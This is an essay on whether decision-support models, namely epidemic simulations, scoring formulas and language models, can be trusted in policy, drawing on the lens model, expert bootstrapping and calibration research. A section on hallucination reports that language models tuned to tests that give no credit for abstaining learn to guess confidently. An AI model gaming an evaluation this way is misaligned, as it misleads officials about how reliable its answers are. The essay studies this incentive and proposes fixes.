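# Can Model-Based Advice Be Trusted in High-Stakes Policy When Its Developers' Assumptions Go Unexamined?

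## Decision-support models and the assumptions inside them

A decision-support model is a simulation, a scoring formula or a language model whose output people use as advice for a decision. Governments consult such models on when to close schools in an epidemic, which families a child-welfare agency should visit and where to send help in a disaster. Developers choose what a model measures, which information it takes in, and whose judgement or which records it copies. The officials who receive the output usually see a number, a ranking or a few paragraphs of text, and seldom see those choices. Whether they can trust the advice depends partly on how often it has been right and partly on what the developers assumed, and both can be hard to find out.

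An epidemic model is a typical simulation. Its developers divide a population into groups (susceptible, infected, recovered), write rules for how people move from one group to the next, and have a computer apply the rules day by day. To advise on school closures, they run the model once with schools open and once with them shut, then compare the number of infections.

A scoring formula is much smaller. It gives a weight to each of a few facts about a case and adds them up. A family reported to a child-abuse hotline might score 14 points out of 20, and a rule determines the response to that score. Needs scores work the same way, including the algorithm Australia has used to assign older people to levels of aged care.

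A language model produces text by predicting what comes next, based on patterns in an enormous body of writing. If an official asks one whether a town should close its schools at a given rate of hospital admissions, it may give a fluent recommendation with reasons. Its developers chose which texts to train it on and which answers to favour in preference training, even though nobody wrote an epidemic equation or a table of weights for that recommendation. Preference training adjusts the model towards answers that human raters, or a model of those raters, score highly.

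Borgonovo (2022), in *Mind the Assumptions*, separates models of phenomena, whose equations come from a theory of how the phenomenon works, from models of data, where the analyst assumes a mathematical form and fits it to records. The epidemic simulation is a model of phenomena, while language models and many scores are models of data. A model of data may have no theory behind its form, which is one reason people worry about its reliability.

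### Where the assumptions enter

A hypothetical river county has twenty low-lying districts and enough buses to evacuate five of them before a flood arrives. It commissions a score that rates each district from 0 to 100, and it sends the buses to the five districts with the highest scores.

The developers need an outcome for the score to predict. The county cares about deaths and serious injuries, but the last two floods killed eleven people in total, too few to fit a formula to. There are thousands of insurance claims, so the developers use those instead. A district of uninsured tenants will therefore score low however many of them are in danger. Researchers call a recorded substitute like this a proxy label, and *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) collects the known ways proxies go wrong. One is "label choice bias". Obermeyer and colleagues found that a poorly chosen label had introduced racial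 disparities in access to health resources. Another, "omitted payoffs bias", arises when decision-makers care about things the predicted outcome leaves out, such as the harm a night on a bus does to a frail patient. Sometimes even the ideal outcome has no agreed definition. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (2021) points out that a person's life can stabilise and destabilise several times after a child-welfare intervention, so it is unclear what would count as success.

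The county's developers next choose the cues, the pieces of information about each case that the model uses. They pick elevation, distance from the river, the share of residents over 75 and the share of households without a car. According to *Modeling Social Systems* (2025), such a choice often reflects subjective judgements about which factors are relevant, measurable and available. Availability probably influences the choice more than developers would like. For example, they can get car ownership from the census, but no register records which residents have a neighbour who would drive them.

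The developers then have to decide how to combine the cues. Suppose they reduce them to two numbers between 0 and 1, one for the expected depth of water and one for the share of people who cannot leave unaided. The Weir district has 0.9 and 0.1, and the Mill district has 0.5 and 0.4. Adding the numbers gives Weir 1.0 and Mill 0.9, so Weir gets the buses. Multiplying them gives Weir 0.09 and Mill 0.20, so Mill gets them instead. Addition treats deep water and immobility as separate dangers, while multiplication treats deep water as dangerous only to the extent that people cannot get away from it. The choice between them is a structural assumption, which concerns what a model contains and how its parts connect rather than the value of a number in it.

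*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) describes a comparison in which Marco Ajelli and colleagues gave two epidemic simulations identical starting conditions. One represented individual people and a realistic network of contacts between them, while the other assumed that people within each local population mix evenly. The simulations produced very similar peak times, but the share of the population infected was larger, by 5% to 10%, in the evenly mixed version. Ajelli and colleagues attributed this difference to the mixing assumption. A planner could therefore use either model to estimate when the epidemic will peak, but the choice of model matters when estimating how many hospital beds will be needed.

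Varying a model's inputs does not reveal the assumptions built into its structure. Borgonovo works through a 1913 formula for how much stock a firm should order, Q = √(240 × M × S / C), where M is monthly demand, S the setup cost of an order and C the price of a unit. With M = 4,500, S = 3.5 and C = 75, the result is 224.5 units. When Borgonovo lets the inputs range over plausible values (2,000 to 7,000 for demand, 2 to 5 for the setup cost, 50 to 100 for the price), the result ranges from about 100 to 400. Every figure in that range still assumes steady demand, because the formula cannot represent any other kind. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), which examines how uncertain inputs affect the performance of climate policies, states the same limit on its own results, which describe uncertainty only given the structure of the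 chosen framework.

The formula also needs weights. The developers can fit them to what happened in past floods, which makes an outcome-trained model, or to ten emergency officers' rankings of old cases, which makes an expert-trained model. Both past floods came from the river in winter, and a summer cloudburst that floods the streets through the drains may threaten entirely different districts. The officers have all served on the river, so they may also have river floods in mind when they rank cases. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) proposes questions that would make an agency write down such gaps. In its example of a child-welfare hotline, the law changed in mid-2019 so that teachers and sports coaches also had to report suspicions. A score fitted to earlier calls would then be applied to kinds of calls that were rare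 in its data.

The last assumption is about how the model will be used, and often people other than the developers make it. The developers built the county's score to rank districts for buses. In a wet spring the mayor's office reads a score of 30 as "safe to stay", but a ranking doesn't measure absolute danger, and the sixth-ranked district may still be deadly in a bad flood. *Mathematical models* (2024) describes models that move from "what if" exploration to prediction, and whose defenders say "this is just a study model" when criticized. In its discussion of school closures, *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* (2025) holds that models generally cannot determine the right course of action on their own, though they can help people understand the ethical consequences of each option. The county, for example, cannot determine from flood records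 how much risk to the bus drivers is acceptable.

Only some of these choices are documented. *Toward Methodical Discovery and Handling of Hidden Assumptions in Complex Systems* (Harel, Aßmann and colleagues, 2023) sorts hidden assumptions by who knows about them. Some go unwritten because everyone involved knows them. Others are in code or documents that customers cannot see. The most troublesome are those that both developers and users miss despite diligent work. Outside review helps less than one might hope, because specialists check what is in a design and little in it reminds them of what is missing. In the county, a reviewer may question the weight on car ownership without noticing that the score is wrong for a daytime flood because the census counts people where they sleep.

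### Noise, blind spots and confidence

Expert judgements contain two kinds of error, which averaging affects very differently. Noise is error that varies from one judgement to the next. Suppose the Mill district's true need is 60, and five officers working separately estimate it at 52, 66, 58, 63 and 61. One estimate is off by 8 points, but the average is exactly 60. An exact match is lucky with only five officers. In general, if independent errors have a typical size (standard deviation) of s, the average of n judgements has a typical error of s/√n. If each officer's typical error is 10 points, averaging twenty-five estimates reduces it to 2.

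A blind spot is an error that the experts share. If all five officers forget the district's dialysis clinic, which raises the true need from 60 to 75, their average is still 60. Five hundred officers who forgot it would also average about 60, and their close agreement would make the wrong figure look more reliable than one officer's guess.

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of statements that prove correct. If a source is well calibrated, about 90 of every 100 statements made with 90% confidence will be correct. If only 75 are correct, the source's overconfidence is 15 percentage points, which is the average stated confidence minus the share of correct statements. A planner who relied on the stated confidence and set aside reserves for 10 failures would face 25.

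A model's overall overconfidence figure can hide bad calibration. A model might attach 90% confidence to 50 forecasts, of which 40 prove right, and 60% to another 50, of which 35 prove right. Its average confidence and its share of correct forecasts are both 75%, so its overall overconfidence is zero. But the forecasts it marked 90% came true only 80% of the time, and officials are most likely to act on those.

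### Track record and inspection as grounds for trust

Neither a minister nor the developers could follow a large simulation step by step. The philosopher Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know all of those elements. Humphreys argues that most simulations are essentially opaque to humans because they run too fast and are too complex for any person or group to reproduce.

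The definition makes opacity relative to a person, which matters for policy. A clerk could compute the county's four-cue score by hand, so the score is not essentially opaque. It is still opaque to a mayor who has never heard about the insurance claims, though one conversation would be enough to explain them.

Someone who cannot follow a model's computation has two other grounds for trusting it. One is its track record, meaning how often its outputs have proved right in similar cases. The other is inspection of its assumptions, which means finding out what the developers took for granted and asking whether it holds in the present case.

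Durán and Formanek argue philosophically for relying on signs outside the computation. Their position, computational reliabilism, adapts Alvin Goldman's idea that a belief is justified when it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman illustrates this with an espresso machine. A good cup makes the next one more likely to be good if the machine is reliable, but not if the cup was a lucky one from a bad machine. Likewise, researchers may believe a simulation's results without checking every step, provided the simulation is reliable and they can give reasons for thinking so.

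Durán and Formanek name four sources for such reasons:

- verification and validation, which check that the program solves its equations correctly and that its results match measurements;
- robustness analysis, which looks for results on which differently built models agree;
- the history of successes and failures of the techniques that went into the model;
- expert knowledge.

Verification and validation are strong grounds for trusting a model because they rest on mathematics and measurement. Expert knowledge by itself is rather weak because it can be idiosyncratic. Robustness analysis depends on comparing models that really differ. If every flood model in the comparison leaves out the drains, their agreement doesn't show that the drains can safely be ignored.

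Humphreys later raised an objection that matters for policy, which is that a rare error can be grave enough to destroy trust in a process even though its record of success has barely changed. Durán's *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (2025) uses the first Ariane 5 rocket as an example. Its guidance software included modules that had worked properly in Ariane 4. Ariane 5 flew differently, and a value for horizontal velocity exceeded the largest number that a 16-bit integer can hold. The rocket destroyed itself about 37 seconds after launch. Durán replies that some grave errors are random bad luck, which can be tested by running the program again under similar conditions. If the same error returns, it is systematic, and the indicator of reliability was inadequate, incorrect or missing. This diagnosis seems right, but it is less reassuring as a safeguard, because the check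 missing in the Ariane case concerned an assumption about flight conditions, and the history of successful flights gave no sign of the problem.

A high success rate can also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) discusses a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on more than 1,850 identity photographs to sort faces into "criminal" and "non-criminal". Its accuracy was about 95%. When the researchers retrained it on randomly assigned labels, accuracy fell to 48%, so the network had picked up something real in the photographs. Durán argues that it still gives no reason to believe that a given person is a criminal, because facial traits alone cannot support that belief and the labels are not grounded in a scientific account of crime. He uses the case to argue against transparency, since displaying the network's inner functions would not have helped.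 But asking what "criminal" stood for (here, people whom the police wanted or courts had convicted) also means inspecting an assumption, just as asking why a flood score predicts insurance claims does. The two grounds for trust are therefore less separate than they appear in the philosophical dispute.

*Challenges for Computational Reliabilism* (Alvarado, 2024) lists as one difficulty for the theory that a system's internal features are indispensable to its reliability. The most developed reply is *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026), which accepts much of the theory but objects to how Durán and Formanek apply it. Schmidt and Blatt argue that reliability belongs to the person and the machine together. If a rescue robot's screen reads "door, 100%", a developer who knows the system's limits will treat the label with caution, while a novice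 will take it as beyond doubt. The same output is then part of a reliable process for the developer and an unreliable one for the novice. They add that the required rate of true beliefs should rise with the moral stakes, so a model good enough for routing buses on a normal day may not be good enough in a flood.

Schmidt and Blatt also argue that most users and most of the public are in no position to judge, and need independent certifiers to do it for them. The certifiers need what they call a construction model, which lists the crucial design choices, the problems the developers foresee in use, and what the developers have done about them. So an approach meant to avoid demands for transparency still requires some. This modest requirement fits the county well, because someone competent has to see the list but nobody has to explain every computation to the mayor.

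Inspection can miss assumptions that were never listed, and a plausible assumption may still be false. Durán and Formanek regard trust in a model's assumptions as at best necessary, never sufficient, for trusting its results. There are structured methods, such as sensitivity auditing, which *Mathematical models* recommends, but none of them tests whether a reasonable-looking assumption is true.

### Why high-stakes policy often lacks a track record

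The events that matter most are rare, so a trial period may not include one. If a severe flood comes on average once in fifty years, there is an 82% chance that ten years of trial use will contain none. A short run of successes is also weak evidence that a model is reliable. A model with a 14% chance of failing on each occasion would still succeed twenty times in a row about 5% of the time. To rule out a 1% failure rate with the same confidence, the county would need about 300 floods without a failure.

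Outcomes also come late. *Mathematical models* cites an extreme example, attempts to predict leakage from underground nuclear waste a million years ahead. Even a child-welfare decision can take years to show its effects, and by then the agency's formula, staff and governing law may have changed. On climate simulation, Durán and Formanek concede that scarce data make validation difficult and that justification has to rely more on expert knowledge, which is awkward because they rate that source as weak on its own.

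The third difficulty is that the decision changes what anyone can observe, which would be true even if floods were frequent and the results immediate. Suppose the score ranks the Mill district first, buses evacuate it, the district floods and nobody dies. The death count would be the same whether the evacuation saved lives or was unnecessary. If the developers then refit the formula to the new records, high-scoring districts will look safe, and the buses may go elsewhere next time. *Ground(less) Truth* lists this problem as intervention effects, alongside selective labels, where a decision determines whose outcomes are recorded at all. Intervention effects also arise in the child-welfare hotline in *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, where the screener's decision on a call affects the outcome that the score is supposed to predict.

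*Mathematical models*, following the historian of science Naomi Oreskes, notes that a model combines theory, data, boundaries and algorithms, so even when a prediction visibly fails, the result does not show which of them was at fault. A correct result does not show that the model's assumptions are right, either. If someone spent $10 on apples at $2 each and oranges at $1 each, six different combinations are possible, and a model that assumes any one of them will match the total exactly.

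Parts of a model may still have a track record. The county can and should compare its forecasts of water depth with river gauge readings after every ordinary storm. It cannot check in the same way how many deaths a given depth would cause, or whether claims were a sensible outcome to predict. There is some danger that people will trust these parts of the model because the depth forecasts are well tested.

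These problems are not a reason to return to unaided judgement. An emergency officer who ranks the districts without a formula relies on the same two floods, and may not be able to list the cues behind the ranking. A written score can at least be shown to someone who knows about the clinic. A language model's advice is harder to check this way, because it comes with no table of weights and the reasons in its answer are also generated text. The assumptions that can be inspected are mostly the developers' choices of training texts, raters and tests, which the official who asked the question may be unable to see.

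## What the mathematics says about copying experts

The river county has had too few deadly floods to learn from, so its developers could fit their score to ten emergency officers' rankings of old cases. The officers know much about which districts are in danger, but their judgment varies from day to day and they may share mistakes. Some simple mathematics shows how much of their knowledge and of each kind of error ends up in the formula, and why pooled experts, simulations and language models can all look more certain than they should.

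### The lens model equation

The algebra comes from the lens model, which the psychologist Egon Brunswik developed from an idea of his colleague Fritz Heider. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, describe it as a picture with something a person cannot observe directly, such as tomorrow's weather, on one side and the person's judgement of it on the other. The cues lie between them like a lens. Each cue has some relation to the truth and some to the judgement, and the judgement is accurate to the extent that the two sets of relations match.

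Researchers usually measure accuracy as a correlation, which is 1 when judgements plotted against outcomes form a straight rising line and 0 when the two have no linear relation. In a 1955 study, Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. The median correlation between a psychologist's estimates and the patients' scores on a standard IQ test was 0.47.

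To split such a figure into parts, an analyst needs a set of cases with the cues, the expert's judgement and the true outcome all on record. The analyst fits two linear formulas (a weight for each cue, then a sum) to the same cues. One predicts the outcome and the other predicts the expert's judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, set out the two regressions, which in short form are

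Y_e = Ŷ_e + ε_e

Y_s = Ŷ_s + ε_s

Here Y_e is the outcome and Y_s is the judgement (e stands for environment, s for subject). The terms with hats are the parts that the weighted cues predict, and the ε terms are the remainders.

If both Y_e and Y_s have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is the average of their product. Multiplying out gives four products, but the two that pair a prediction with a remainder average to zero, because least-squares fitting leaves remainders that are uncorrelated with every cue and so with every weighted sum of cues. The predictions have standard deviations R_e and R_s, and the remainders have √(1−R_e²) and √(1−R_s²). The result is the lens model equation, in the form Ledyard Tucker gave it in 1964:

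r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

Its terms have these meanings:

- r_a is the expert's accuracy, the correlation between judgement and outcome.
- R_e is how well the best linear formula on these cues predicts the outcome.
- R_s is how well a linear formula predicts the expert's own judgements. It falls below 1 if the expert is inconsistent, or uses the cues in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce.
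- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It is 1 if the expert weights the cues in the right proportions.
- C is the correlation between the two remainders. It is positive if the expert knows something true that the linear formulas leave out.

Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) call the equation a mathematical identity in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*. It holds for any such set of cases, however the expert reasoned.

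An expert-trained model of this linear kind outputs Ŷ_s, the predictable part of the expert's judgement. (Psychologists call the practice bootstrapping, a name that statisticians use for something unrelated.) Since the copy is itself a weighted sum of the cues, a linear formula predicts it perfectly. Setting R_s to 1 in the equation removes everything after the plus sign and leaves the copy's validity, meaning its correlation with the outcome:

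validity of the copy = G·R_e

R_s has gone, so the copy no longer suffers from the expert's inconsistency. G is still there, and if the officers give too much weight to distance from the river, the copy gives it too much weight every time. C has gone too, which is a loss whenever it was positive. Suppose the officers sense that deep water matters mainly where people cannot leave, so that in effect they multiply the two cues. A linear copy adds them, and that piece of knowledge is lost. The copy's advantage over the expert is the difference between the gain and the loss:

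G·R_e·(1−R_s) − C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

### Twenty-nine psychologists and their copies

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) starts with a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates how likely each caller is to attempt suicide and only occasionally learns what happened. Goldberg asks whether anyone could improve such ratings without collecting outcomes. He needed a task where outcomes were available to test whether copying the expert could do this.

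Paul Meehl had gathered the records of 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed with either psychosis or neurosis. Twenty-nine clinical psychologists rated every patient on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic, seeing only the patient's scores on the 11 scales of a personality questionnaire, the MMPI. Clinicians at the time believed that the diagnostic information lay in the pattern across the scales. If they were right, a weighted sum of the scores would be a poor substitute for a clinician's judgment. Goldberg made a copy of each psychologist by fitting 11 weights to that psychologist's ratings, without using the diagnoses. He then compared the ratings of both the psychologist and the copy with the diagnoses.

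The average psychologist had G = 0.68, R_e = 0.46, R_s = 0.77 and C = 0.08. The linear part of the equation is 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 = 0.24, and the residual part is 0.08 × 0.89 × 0.64 = 0.05. They add up to 0.29, compared with a measured validity of 0.28 (the inputs are rounded averages). The copy's validity is 0.68 × 0.46 = 0.31.

| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
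| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Copy of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Copy of the average of all 29 | 0.33 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Simple actuarial formula | 0.44 |
| Best linear formula on the 11 scales | 0.46 |

Copying produced the rise from 0.28 to 0.31. Removing inconsistency added about 0.07, and discarding what the psychologists knew beyond the linear formula subtracted nearly 0.05. The gain is small but fairly dependable, since 25 of the 29 copies did better than the psychologists they were based on. When Goldberg fitted the copies on only a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they still did better in 72% of the comparisons.

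Averaging all 29 psychologists did better than copying one of them. Like copying, averaging cancels noise, but it also keeps the valid knowledge that a linear copy discards. C, which measures that knowledge, rose to 0.13 in the average, presumably because noise had diluted it in the individual psychologists' ratings. A linear copy of the average was therefore less accurate than the average itself (0.33 versus 0.35). The drawback of averaging is that every psychologist has to rate every patient, while a copy needs them only once, when it is built.

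The largest gap, between the copy at 0.31 and the ceiling at 0.46, comes entirely from wrong weighting. With G at 1, the copy would have reached the ceiling. Correcting the weights would have added 0.15, about five times what copying added, but nobody can correct them without diagnoses to check against. The actuarial formula, which is based on such records, adds three of the scales and subtracts two others. It scored 0.44 without finely adjusted weights, so the exact weights matter little once a formula uses suitable scales with the right signs. The 0.46 is a ceiling only for weighted sums of these 11 scores. Better cues could raise it, and a different type of formula might too.

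Copying can also fail on the same task with the same experts. In one of the seven groups, with 181 patients, the typical psychologist scored 0.20 and the copy scored 0.13. G was 0.24 and C was 0.19, so about half of the psychologists' accuracy came from outside the linear formula. The best linear formula for that group reached 0.55. An agency that replaced its psychologists with copies for that group would have made worse predictions, and it would have needed the patients' diagnoses to discover this.

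On Goldberg's task, at least, the psychologists' weights added almost nothing to knowing the direction of each cue. *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972) reports an experiment in which an assistant gave each cue a random weight but kept its direction, so that a higher score on a scale of psychotic symptoms still counted towards psychosis. Ten thousand such formulas averaged 0.30 on Goldberg's patients, almost the same as the copies' 0.31. Equal weights scored 0.34. Robyn Dawes wrote "I was wrong" about his 1971 explanation, which was that a copy distils an expert's wisdom.

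In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that people are good at choosing and coding cues but bad at combining them. His example is a study by Hillel Einhorn in which doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and then rated the severity of each case. The severity ratings had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had coded did predict survival. A developer could therefore have built a useful formula by fitting the coded features to survival, while copying the severity ratings would have produced a formula that was consistent but useless for predicting survival.

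### Why consulting more experts can worsen overconfidence

A correlation does not change when every estimate is too high or too low by the same amount. If the officers place every district 8 points too high, the order of the districts and r_a stay the same. This error is harmless when the county is sending five buses to the five neediest districts, and Dawes defends correlation by arguing that most social choices are comparative in this way. But the error matters a great deal if the county uses the figures to decide how many hospital beds to prepare.

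Suppose each officer's estimate of a district's need equals the true need plus a shared error of 8 and independent noise with a standard deviation of 10. The average of n officers' estimates is still off by 8, and its remaining noise has a standard deviation of 10/√n. An analyst who knows about the noise but not the shared error will report a 95% interval of the average plus or minus 1.96 × 10/√n. This interval contains the true need only if the noise in the average, measured in its own standard deviations, falls between −1.96 − 0.8√n and 1.96 − 0.8√n. As n grows, that range moves further below zero while the noise nearly always stays close to zero, so the interval becomes less likely to contain the true need.

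| Officers consulted | Reported margin | Typical error of the average | How often the 95% interval contains the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±19.6 | 12.8 | 87% |
| 5 | ±8.8 | 9.2 | 57% |
| 20 | ±4.4 | 8.3 | 5% |
| 100 | ±2.0 | 8.1 | almost never |

Consulting more officers does improve the estimate, reducing its typical error from 12.8 to 8.1. But the error falls by little more than a third, while the reported margin shrinks to a tenth of its size. Overconfidence rises from 8 percentage points with one officer to 90 with twenty.

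The analyst cannot detect the shared error from the officers' answers alone. Subtracting one estimate from another cancels it, so every measure of disagreement reflects only the private noise. Finding it requires comparing the estimates with an outcome, or with the view of someone who does not share the error. If the analyst allowed for a shared error of typical size 8 in an unknown direction, the margin of error could not fall below about ±15.7, however many officers took part. By the same calculation, even an unlimited number of these officers would give a less precise estimate than three officers whose errors were the same overall size but independent.

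Adding one different kind of expert can reduce error more than adding many similar ones. Suppose an outsider who has worked on cloudbursts gives estimates that run 8 points too low on average. Averaging this outsider's estimate with one officer's cancels the biases and leaves a typical error of about 7.1, which is smaller than the error from averaging a hundred officers. In practice, nobody knows the biases in advance and two experts' errors will seldom cancel so neatly, but the example is still a reason to choose the next adviser for a different background.

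A model trained on expert ratings reproduces the experts' shared error in full. If the ratings are 8 points too high, the constant in the formula is also 8 points too high. Collecting more ratings shrinks the formula's standard errors but doesn't correct the constant. The weights can be wrong for the same reason. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that when judges share misconceptions about a piece of information, a simulation of the judges will misuse it too.

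Much the same thing happens in a simulation whose developers vary its parameters but not its structure. Suppose they run an epidemic model a thousand times with different infection rates and lengths of illness, and report the range that covers 95% of the runs. If the assumption that people mix evenly makes every run overstate the share of people infected by 8 percentage points, and uncertainty about the parameters spreads the results with a standard deviation of 10 points, the reported range will contain the true share about 87% of the time, as with a single officer.

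Running the model ten thousand times instead would not change that, because extra runs only trace the same range more smoothly. Better knowledge of the parameters makes the problem worse. If new hospital data cut the spread to 5 points, the range would contain the truth 64% of the time, and at 2.5 points, 11% of the time. The developers' careful work would make the model look more trustworthy, but the mixing assumption would be as wrong as before. To see its effect, the developers would have to change the model's structure, as Ajelli and colleagues did when they compared even mixing with a realistic network of contacts.

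### How tests reward guessing

The way developers test language models also encourages them to sound sure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare the models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, while "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing has the higher expected score whenever p is above zero.

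Suppose a model can answer 60 questions correctly on a 100-question test and has a one-in-four chance of guessing each of the other 40. If it abstains on those 40, it scores 60. If it guesses, it averages 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones. A developer who compares the two versions by score will pick the one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know".

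The published version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), adds an experiment in which four leading models of late 2025 answered 4,326 factual questions. The researchers then added a simple safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the safeguard lowered the ordinary score from 0.71 to 0.61, but raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52 when a point was deducted for each wrong answer. The other three models showed the same reversal, so a laboratory that goes by the ordinary score would have reason to leave the safeguard out.

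How far this explains the behaviour of real models is less certain than the algebra. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that preference training and other methods have reduced false answers a good deal, and they offer the scoring incentive as a reason the problem persists. The argument is also stronger on whether a model answers than on how sure it sounds. A right-or-wrong score doesn't depend on stated confidence, so it removes any pressure to hedge but doesn't directly reward sounding certain.

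Kalai and colleagues prove that a model can also produce false statements after the first stage of its training, in which it learns to predict text, even if every sentence in that text was true. The clearest case is facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a calibrated model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at that stage. This is because the share of facts seen only once is an estimate of how much the sample has missed altogether, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. The officers' copy was wrong because the officers were, but this model fills gaps with plausible dates even when its sources contain no errors.

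Examiners have long discouraged guessing by taking marks off for wrong answers. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points, a guess with probability p of being correct earns p − (1−p)·t/(1−t) on average. This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is 3 points for a threshold t of 75% and 9 points for 90%. Kalai and colleagues propose printing the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust how readily it answers to the harm an error would do. They point out that a made-up meaning for an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. Somebody has to choose t for advice on evacuation or medicine, and the developers of a general test cannot make that judgement about harm for every user.

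### Proper scoring

A penalty with a threshold determines when a forecaster should answer. A score can elicit an honest probability only if it depends on the probability the forecaster states. The usual choice is the Brier score, (q − a)², where q is the stated probability that the answer is right, and a is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better.

Suppose the answer really has probability p of being right. The expected score is then

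p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term does not depend on q, and the square is smallest when q = p. The best report is therefore the true probability, and statisticians call a score with this property proper. If p is 70%, reporting 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, reporting 100% gives 0.30, and reporting 50% gives 0.25.

Some penalties for misplaced confidence lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and a, someone with a 70% chance of being right would expect to lose 0.42 by saying 70% but only 0.30 by saying 100%, so a penalty that appears to punish overconfidence would encourage it.

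Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, used the Brier score to train a language model. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and its reward is one point for a right answer minus the Brier score. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports p as its confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². The answer most likely to be right therefore has the highest expected reward, and the model gains nothing by giving a surely wrong answer with zero confidence to avoid the penalty. The logarithmic score is also proper but doesn't work here, because it gives an answer with a 30% chance of being right a lower expected reward than one that is certainly wrong.

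The method worked well on the kind of question used in training, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers was 0.37 with a reward for correctness alone and 0.03 with the Brier term added. Accuracy hardly changed (63.0% against 62.1%). On six other sets of questions, training for correctness alone widened the gap from 0.40 to 0.46, while the combined reward narrowed it to 0.21. That is a large improvement, but confidence figures that are off by 21 percentage points on average would still badly mislead an official. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the idea, using the same reward of correctness minus the Brier score.

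Calibration alone is also of limited use. In Goldberg's data, 47% of the patients were diagnosed with psychosis. A forecaster who gave every patient a 47% chance of that diagnosis would be perfectly calibrated but would not help the hospital distinguish between patients.

### Opinions, events and missing outcomes

Damani and colleagues' proof about the Brier score holds for whatever label the developers record as the right answer. It shows that the best report is the probability that the model's answer matches that label. If the label is an expert's opinion rather than an event, the model therefore learns the chance that the expert would agree, not the chance of the event.

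A model can match experts' forecasts closely and still be far off about what happens. Suppose that in 100 situations like the present one, the county's officers would forecast a dangerous flood 90 times, and such a flood would follow 60 times. A model trained on the officers' forecasts with a proper score should report 90%. It is then calibrated to the officers but overstates the chance of a dangerous flood by 30 percentage points. Preference training has the same limit because its labels record what raters favour, and a rater may favour a confident answer without knowing whether it is true. Even the outcomes in Goldberg's study were diagnoses that other clinicians had made from fuller information.

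The lens model equation measures experts against weighted sums. A more flexible copy, such as a neural network, could keep some of the knowledge that a linear copy discards, but it could also reproduce the experts' more complicated mistakes. For language models, the equation is therefore a general guide to what copying does, and an analyst can't fill it in with numbers. Karelaia and Hogarth note that C can reflect cues that the judge used but the researchers never recorded, which no method of copying can recover. They add that correlations treat errors in both directions as equally serious, which few flood planners would accept.

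A more serious difficulty for policy is that estimating G requires outcomes, and agencies copy experts mostly where outcomes are missing. They therefore cannot compute the number they need to judge how good the copy is. They can still measure R_s and how closely the experts agree with one another, but neither is a substitute. Goldberg found that R_s was unrelated to a psychologist's accuracy. Copies of psychologists close to the group average did about as well as the average, while copies of those further from it did either much better or much worse.

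There is still a case for copying experts without outcome data. Camerer (1981), in *General Conditions for the Success of Bootstrapping Models*, concluded that copying improves judgements slightly under almost any realistic conditions, and so recommended it where outcomes are missing or vague. Karelaia and Hogarth's averages across 259 task environments support this, with a validity of 0.64 for the copies and 0.55 for the judges. But they had to leave out studies without outcome data, so the evidence comes from the tasks where copying is least needed. Goldberg thought it reasonable to assume that the result also holds for tasks without such data. The benefit of removing noise probably does, since people are inconsistent in every kind of task. There is much less reason to assume that G is as high in those tasks, because experts who never learn how their cases turned out have had little chance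 to correct their weights.

A county in this position might do as well with equal weights, which need only a list of cues and whether each one raises or lowers the score. Equal weights beat the copies on Goldberg's patients, and a reviewer can check them in minutes. But the officers would still choose the cues and their directions, so if none of them thinks of the dialysis clinic, the equal-weight score will omit it, just as a copy would.

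## Studies comparing experts, their copies and models trained on outcomes

Models trained to copy experts' judgements inherit more of the experts' error on some tasks than on others. Where outcomes are recorded, researchers can compare the expert, the copy and a model trained on the outcomes. They can then measure the inherited error by how much the outcome-trained model outperforms the copy.

### How much copies improve on their judges

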